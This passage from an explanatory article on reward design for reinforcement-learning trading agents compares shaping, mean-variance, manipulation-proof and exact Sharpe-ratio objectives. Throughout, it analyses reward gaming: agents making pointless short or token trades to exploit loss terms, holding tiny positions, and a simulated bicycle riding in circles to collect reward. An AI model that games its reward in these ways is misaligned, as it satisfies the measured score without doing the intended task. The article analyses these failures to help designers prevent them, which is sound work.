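Instead of rewarding each trade, a designer can score the total number of trades. Freqtrade provides a sample loss function that does this for its strategy optimiser, which isn't a reinforcement learning agent. Lower losses are better, and the function's trade-count term reduces the loss by 0.25 when a strategy makes exactly 600 trades, and by less the further the total is from 600.

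The incentive to add trades is weak, since a strategy with 100 trades already gets a reduction of 0.17. Suppose new settings add 100 pointless trades to those 100, each with a round-trip cost of 0.3%. The count term improves by about 0.03, but the profit term gets worse by 0.10. Making the extra trades tiny doesn't help, because the function adds up the percentage profit of each trade regardless of the trade's size.

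However, the function also rewards short trades. If the original trades lasted 300 minutes on average and the pointless ones last five minutes, the average falls to about 150 minutes, which lowers the loss by 0.20. The overall score improves by 0.12 even though the pointless trades lose money. So a target that looks safe on its own can reward pointless trading when combined with another term.

MoniGoMani, a strategy package for the same bot, sets a minimum number of trades for a different reason. Two of its three scoring functions penalise strategies that trade less than the minimum, to prevent overfitting to a few long trades. The concern is sensible because a few lucky trades can earn a high Sharpe ratio, but token trades would meet the minimum without providing evidence of skill. The third function, which MoniGoMani recommends only for later refinement, favours fewer trades within a range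 the user chooses.

A designer who knows when trading would have been right can penalise inactivity only when it is a mistake. *Trading-R1* (2025) trains a language model to choose among ratings from strong sell to strong buy. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct rating, including a correct "hold", and between −1 and −1.5 for choosing "hold" when the label is a buy or sell rating. Pointless trades earn nothing extra. But the scheme depends on the labels, and with real prices it is hard to tell whether a trade was a good decision or a lucky one.

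Sometimes the designer can remove a reward for inactivity instead of adding one for trading. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (Lejmi, 2026) limits a market maker's inventory with a cap and a loss limit instead of a penalty, so that the agent would not earn a higher reward if it stopped quoting prices.

### A bonus the agent has to pay back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that can't change which policy is best. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from state *s* to state *s*′, it receives an extra

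*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Without discounting, *γ* is 1, so the agent earns a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the same amount back if it returns.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the need to take back a bonus with a simulated bicycle from a 1998 study by Randløv and Alstrøm. They rewarded the agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles around its starting point. An agent that repeatedly opens and closes positions to collect a bonus is doing much the same thing. In the Freqtrade example, subtracting 25 from the reward whenever the agent closed a position would turn the entry bonus into potential-based shaping, apart from discounting.

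The guarantee holds because the intermediate potentials cancel when the algorithm adds up the rewards. Over a whole undiscounted episode, the extra reward equals the final potential minus the starting one. The agent can't change the starting potential, and *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the designer has to set the final one to zero. Otherwise an agent could buy just before the episode ended and keep the bonus. With the final potential at zero, shaping changes every policy's total reward by the same amount.

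If holding cash was optimal before shaping, it remains optimal afterwards. Shaping also can't remove the cash trap shown in the earlier table, because it doesn't change the difference in total reward between policies. The coin-toss agent's dividing line would stay at 35%. Shaping does change when the agent receives its rewards, which can help an algorithm that has not yet learned to look far ahead.

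In the earlier example, buying costs 0.05% and the asset gains 0.03% on the first day. An agent that considers only the next reward therefore stays in cash. Suppose being invested has a potential of 0.05% and holding cash has a potential of zero. Without discounting, shaping refunds the purchase cost immediately and takes it back when the agent sells:

| Situation | Choice | Next reward without shaping | Next reward with shaping |
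|---|---|---|---|
| In cash | Buy | −0.02% | +0.03% |
| In cash | Stay in cash | 0% | 0% |
| Invested | Hold | +0.03% | +0.03% |
| Invested | Sell | −0.05% | −0.10% |

The agent now has an immediate reason to buy and can learn that holding is profitable. If the asset loses money, an agent that learns the full consequences still does best by staying in cash. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Wiewiora proved in 2003 that this kind of shaping is equivalent to choosing good starting values for the agent. Here, the agent would start with a higher estimate of the value of being invested.

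Good starting values help only if the designer chooses the potential well. Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the potential can affect how fast the agent learns. The basic theorem also requires the potential to stay fixed during training, as Bahrpeyma (2026) emphasises in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*.

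Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the problem. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) cites this risk as a reason to keep profit as the main reward. Its reward penalises overtrading, so the risk applies to discouraging trades as well as encouraging them.

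Another option is PIES, a method described in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, which gradually reduces an ordinary bonus to zero during training. The agent finishes training on the original reward, so it no longer gains from token trades. But if that reward is a Sharpe ratio, the agent also has no reason to keep the larger positions it took while the bonus lasted.

### Why the guarantee doesn't cover a ratio

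The theorem applies to a sum of rewards, but the Sharpe ratio is not a sum. If the designer adds the shaping rewards to the agent's returns before calculating the ratio, a bonus and its later deduction cancel in the average but still affect the standard deviation.

Suppose an agent buys the example asset once, holds it for a year and sells it. Shaping adds 0.1% to the agent's return on the day it buys and subtracts 0.1% on the day it sells. If the agent invests all its capital, its ratio stays at 0.48, because the adjustments are small compared with its daily volatility of 1%. If it invests only 1%, its daily volatility is 0.01%, and the same adjustments reduce its ratio to about 0.36. The two position sizes had equal ratios before shaping, so the guarantee has failed, though the designer may want this difference.

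The designer can avoid this by keeping the shaping rewards outside the ratio, for example by first converting the ratio into a sum. The method in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* rewards each step by the change in the exact ratio, as *Recursive Reward Aggregation* describes, and these changes add up to the final ratio. Shaping rewards added separately would then cancel as usual. For the theorem to apply, the state also has to include enough of the agent's past results to calculate the next change.

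Shaping can also be used with the differential Sharpe ratio if the state includes the running averages. It would then not change which policy earns the most differential reward, but that policy may not have the highest Sharpe ratio. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* criticises the differential ratio for this mismatch.

The exact Sharpe ratio doesn't depend on position size, and potential-based shaping doesn't change that even when the guarantee applies, so a 1% position and a 100% position still score the same. Shaping can help an agent that failed to learn a profitable policy, but it gives an agent with a tiny position no lasting incentive to invest more.

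## Replacing the ratio with another objective

Constants, exposure rules and bonuses are meant to correct the Sharpe ratio's effects without replacing it, but an agent can often get around them with a token trade or a hedged pair. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (Srivastava, Aryan and Singh, 2025) argues that any single measure, including the Sharpe ratio, can encourage this kind of exploitation, and proposes a different reward. Other researchers think the ratio is the right goal and that training should maximise it exactly. The calculations below are worked examples unless a named study reports them.

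### Subtracting a penalty for risk

Mean-variance utility subtracts a penalty for variance from the mean excess return, instead of dividing by volatility. For an agent with a share *w* of its capital in the risky asset, the daily score is

*wm* − (*g*/2)*w*²*s*²

where *g* is the agent's aversion to risk. Profit grows in proportion to the position and the penalty grows with its square, so the penalty hardly matters for a small position and eventually dominates for a large one. The score is highest where its slope, *m* − *gws*², is zero, which gives a best position of

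*w* = *m* / (*gs*²)

When *g* is 6, the best position in the example asset is 0.0003 / (6 × 0.0001), or 50%. The next table compares this score with the Sharpe ratio.

| Share invested | Annual Sharpe ratio | Mean-variance score per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Undefined | 0% |
| 1% | 0.48 | 0.07% |
| 25% | 0.48 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 0.48 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0.48 | 0% |
| 150% | 0.48 | −5.7% |

An agent that holds no position scores zero without any special rule. If the agent can choose any position size, cash is the best choice only when the asset has no edge after costs. In the earlier market-impact example, where the Sharpe ratio favoured the smallest possible position, the best position is 30% when *g* is 6.

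The Sharpe ratio still determines which asset the agent prefers. At the best position size, the score is *m*²/(2*gs*²), the squared Sharpe ratio divided by 2*g*, so an agent that can choose its position size freely does best with the asset that has the highest positive ratio. If every asset loses money, the agent scores best in cash, and extra volatility always lowers its score, whereas it could raise the Sharpe ratio.

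A designer can approximate this objective by rewarding each step with *R* − (*g*/2)*R*², where *R* is the excess return. These rewards add up across steps, so standard algorithms can use them, and the guarantee for potential-based shaping applies. A day with no position earns zero, whatever the agent's past returns. Forgetting to subtract interest does little harm, because it adds almost the same amount to the reward for every position.

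### How the penalty can bring back tiny positions

The designer now has to choose *g*, and a large value makes the agent almost as inactive as before:

| Risk aversion *g* | Best share to invest | Excess return per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 50% | 3.8% |
| 30 | 10% | 0.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.08% |

One way to choose *g* is to decide what share an agent with no special forecasts should hold, then solve the formula for *g*. The right *g* also depends on the units of the returns. If the code records a 1% return as 1 instead of 0.01, the mean becomes 100 times larger and the variance 10,000 times larger, so with *g* still at 6, the best position falls from 50% to 0.5%.

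Restricting position sizes can make the agent hold only cash. A position scores better than cash only if it is less than twice the best size. An agent that can invest only none, half or all of its capital stays out of the example asset when *g* is above 12, because half is then more than twice the best size, even though a smaller position would be worthwhile. The cryptocurrency agents had the same three choices, so a strong volatility penalty could have kept them out of a coin with a small edge.

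*Deep Policy Gradient Methods in Commodity Markets* found that trained agents nearly stopped trading when the risk penalty was too strong. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* describes a similar result with a simulated spacecraft that had to land. An agent trained on the discounted sum of rewards learned to descend smoothly, but one trained on that sum minus the variance of the rewards stayed in the air until the attempt ended. According to the paper, the agent avoided landing because good and bad landings both bring large rewards, which increase the variance. In a simpler navigation task, though, training on the average reward with a variance penalty produced a balanced route.

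Mean-variance utility also doesn't help an agent that fails to learn. With *g* at 3, the best policy for the example asset is to invest everything and hold. But the coin-toss agent that pays 0.1% per round trip ends up in cash if it starts below 42.5% invested, compared with 35% when the reward is profit. The variance penalty further lowers the reward for its early, random trades.

At the other extreme, an agent with no borrowing limit may take enormous positions. For the earlier example of two funds with a correlation of 0.99 and mean excess returns of 0.03% and 0.025% a day, the best portfolio with *g* at 6 is about 440% long the first fund and 394% short the second. As with a volatility target, these hedged positions become much riskier if the correlation falls. Capping gross exposure at 100% changes the best portfolio to 73% long and 27% short, which still earns 3.8% a year more than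 cash. The Sharpe ratio would instead lead the agent to take nearly equal long and short positions, which earn very little.

### A measure designed to resist manipulation

The simple reward *R* − (*g*/2)*R*² wrongly penalizes very large gains. With *g* at 6, the reward peaks at a one-day gain of 16.7% and turns negative above 33%. A measure that Goetzmann and colleagues published in 2007 avoids this by using power utility, a standard model of investor preferences in which more money is always better but each additional dollar matters less.

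They show that investors can game popular performance measures substantially even when trading costs are high, so costs alone don't prevent it. Breaking Down Finance's *Manipulation Proof Performance Measure (MPPM)* gives the formula for the new measure:

*Θ* = 1/((1 − *g*)Δ*t*) × ln[(1/*T*) × Σ((1 + *r*ₜ)/(1 + *f*ₜ))^(1 − *g*)]

Here *r*ₜ is the account's return in period *t*, *f*ₜ is the return on cash, *T* is the number of periods and Δ*t* is the length of each period in years. Risk aversion *g* can be any positive number except 1. The result is the extra annual interest rate over cash that a riskless account would have to pay for an investor with risk aversion *g* to like it as much as the account's actual returns.

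If the agent holds only cash, *r*ₜ equals *f*ₜ in every period. Each fraction is then 1, so their average is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the flat account scores zero. If the designer subtracts 4% interest that the account doesn't earn, a flat account scores about −4%, and every other score falls by about the same amount. With a tiny epsilon, the same mistake gave a flat account a Sharpe score of about −16,000.

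For small returns, the measure is close to annualised mean-variance utility. The table applies it to records from earlier examples, with *g* at 3.

| Record over one year | Annual Sharpe ratio | Manipulation-proof measure |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Undefined | 0% |
| 1% in the example asset | 0.48 | 0.08% |
| 100% in the example asset | 0.48 | 3.8% |
| Ten gains of 0.01% | 3.2 | 0.1% |
| Ten gains of 1% | 3.2 | 9.9% |
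| Ten gains of 1% and one of 10% | 1.9 | 18.5% |

The agent with ten tiny gains no longer scores higher than the one that invested everything, and adding a large gain raises the score instead of lowering it. Past results also no longer affect the best position, because each period adds its own term to the average. In the earlier example where the asset's mean return fell to 0.02% a day for the second half of the year, the best position is two thirds of capital, whether the first half went well or badly. Under the Sharpe ratio, it was a fifth after early gains.

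To train an agent, a designer could reward each step with

[((1 + *r*)/(1 + *f*))^(1 − *g*) − 1] / (1 − *g*)

This reward can leave out the logarithm and the annual scaling, because neither changes which record ranks higher. If *g* is 3 and the interest rate is zero, a 1% gain brings a reward of 0.985% and a 1% loss brings a penalty of 1.015%.

The formula assumes that an account can't lose more than all its money, but one that trades with borrowed money can. With *g* at 3, the code would square 1 + *r*, which removes its sign. A 200% loss would then earn the same reward as a flat day, and a 300% loss the same as a 100% gain. The simulator therefore has to end the episode with a heavy penalty before the account's value reaches zero.

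The measure doesn't distinguish skill from luck in a short record either. The earlier trade, with a 95% chance of gaining 1% and a 5% chance of losing 25%, still scores well after ten straight wins. Over a long record that includes the losses, it would score well below zero.

*Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* notes that some performance measures resist manipulation, but proves that managers with no skill can game any pay scheme meant to reward superior ones. Even clawbacks and penalties for poor results don't prevent this. The proof matters more for how a firm pays people based on their agents' results than for how the agents themselves are rewarded. Few published experiments appear to train trading agents on the manipulation-proof measure, so the case for it rests mainly on the mathematics.

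### Combining several measures

Srivastava and colleagues reward annual return, subtract a penalty for losses, and add two measures of return divided by the portfolio's *beta*, which measures how much the portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio with a beta of 0.5 tends to move half as much as the market. The first measure is the Treynor ratio, which uses annual excess return. The second uses the average return above a benchmark. The designer sets the weight of each part of the reward.

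If the example asset is the whole market, an agent's beta equals its position size, *w*. The Treynor ratio is then *wm*/*w*, or *m*, so position size cancels out as it does in the Sharpe ratio. If the market is also the benchmark, the last term is (*wm* − *m*)/*w*. For a 1% position this equals −99*m*, a severe penalty when the market returns more than cash. But when the market returns less, *m* is negative and the term heavily rewards holding almost nothing.

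Srivastava and colleagues argue that both terms stay bounded because beta typically lies between 0.3 and 3. But their agent can take neutral or short positions, which can have a beta of zero or below. If it shorts the example asset with all its capital, it loses 7.6% a year relative to cash and has a beta of −1. Dividing the loss by the negative beta gives a Treynor ratio of +7.6%, the same as for the profitable long position. The loss still lowers the annual return term, so whether the agent would prefer the short depends on the weights.

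### Multiplying the ratio by profit

A designer can also multiply the Sharpe ratio by a measure of size, such as annual profit in per cent. An agent fully invested in the example asset would score 0.48 × 7.6, or about 3.6, and an agent with 1% invested would score 0.036. Ten gains of 0.01% would score only 0.32 despite their high ratio.

This score keeps rising with borrowing, because the ratio stays the same while profit grows. Ignoring borrowing costs, an agent that holds five times its capital in the asset would score 18. The score also needs a rule for losses. Otherwise, an agent that loses 7.6% a year with a ratio of −0.48 would score +3.6, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one.

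Replacing negative ratios with zero removes negative rewards, but every losing agent then scores the same as one that holds no position, so small improvements to a losing policy don't raise its reward.

A designer worried about overtrading might multiply the Sharpe ratio by profit divided by turnover. Halving every position halves both profit and turnover, so the score still doesn't depend on position size. An agent that buys once and holds would also get a very high score, because its turnover is close to zero. Setting a minimum for turnover in the denominator would limit that score and make it depend on the size of the profit whenever turnover is below the minimum.

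### Maximising the ratio exactly

The argument for keeping the Sharpe ratio is that some of an agent's strange incentives come from the differential Sharpe ratio, which only approximates it. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* removes the approximation error by rewarding changes in the exact ratio. The agent observes the average of its returns so far, the average of their squares and the number of steps.

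The paper's comparison of the two rewards on sector indices used data from 2006 to 2021. In each of ten periods, agents trained on five years of prices. The best of five agents was then chosen using the next year's prices and tested on the year after that. The agents used PPO with the same settings under both rewards.

| Average Sharpe ratio | Exact ratio as reward | Differential ratio as reward |
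|---|---|---|
| Training years | 13.33 | 10.51 |
| Selection year | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| Test year | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The exact reward helped only on prices the agents had already seen, which the paper attributes to overfitting.

The experiment may not have maximised the final ratio either. Its settings came from Sood and colleagues, who used a discount factor of 0.9. If the new agents used the same factor, the discounted changes in the ratio did not add up to its final value, and the agents were rewarded mainly for raising it over the next few weeks.

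The printed formula also divides by zero at the start of every episode, because a single return has no variance. The paper gives no rule for this case, so implementers have to choose a starting reward. That choice also determines the reward for an agent that never trades.

*Recursive Reward Aggregation* leaves the original rewards and observations unchanged. From each state, its algorithm estimates the number, mean and variance of the returns still to come, then calculates their Sharpe ratio. On the same sector indices, its agents averaged a test Sharpe ratio of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for the previous exact method and 0.29 for the differential ratio. But the standard deviations across five runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, respectively, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

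Because the algorithm uses only future returns, an agent's past gains don't give it a reason to reduce its position. But the best choice for the remaining days may not be best for the whole episode. In the example with a lucky first half, the ratio of second-half returns is the same at every position size, although investing a fifth of capital gives the best ratio for the full year. The paper also notes that when outcomes are random, averaging the rewards before combining them can give a different result from averaging afterwards, and it leaves a full analysis to future work. Its definition has the zero-variance problem at the end of the episode, when only one return remains.

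Ma and colleagues guarantee the best possible ratio for decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. Their algorithm starts with a guess *ψ* for the best ratio and finds the policy that maximises

mean² − *ψ*² × variance

The algorithm then replaces *ψ* with that policy's ratio and repeats until the ratio stops rising. It requires the probability of every outcome, which a trader doesn't know. Ma and colleagues tested it only on artificial problems without prices.

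The paper's smallest example has three states with three actions in each. Based on the paper's numbers, the policy with the highest average reward earns 6.17 per step with a ratio of 2.8. The algorithm ends with a policy that earns 4.67 per step with a ratio of 9.9. This is the correct solution to the problem, but it earns about a quarter less in exchange for a steadier income.

Ma and colleagues exclude policies with zero variance by assigning them a large artificial variance. They also subtract the highest riskless reward, so a trader who holds only cash would have a ratio of zero.

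Another difficulty is that squaring the mean hides whether the agent makes or loses money. Ma and colleagues therefore assume that the best ratio is larger than the absolute value of any negative ratio. The assumption fails for an agent that can buy or short the example asset. With a daily cost of 0.01% of the position, the annual ratio is 0.32 for the long position and −0.63 for the short position. The short position has the higher squared ratio, so an algorithm that ignored the sign would choose it and lose money.

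Even when every assumption holds, the exact ratio doesn't determine how much to invest. For a single asset, Ma and colleagues maximise *w*²(*m*² − *ψ*²*s*²), where *w* is the position size and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the asset's return. When *ψ* reaches the best ratio, *m*/*s*, this equals zero for every position size, so a 1% position scores the same as a 100% position. If *ψ* is slightly lower, the largest permitted position scores highest. Mean-variance utility avoids this problem because it doesn't square the mean, so doubling a position doubles the expected profit but quadruples the variance penalty.
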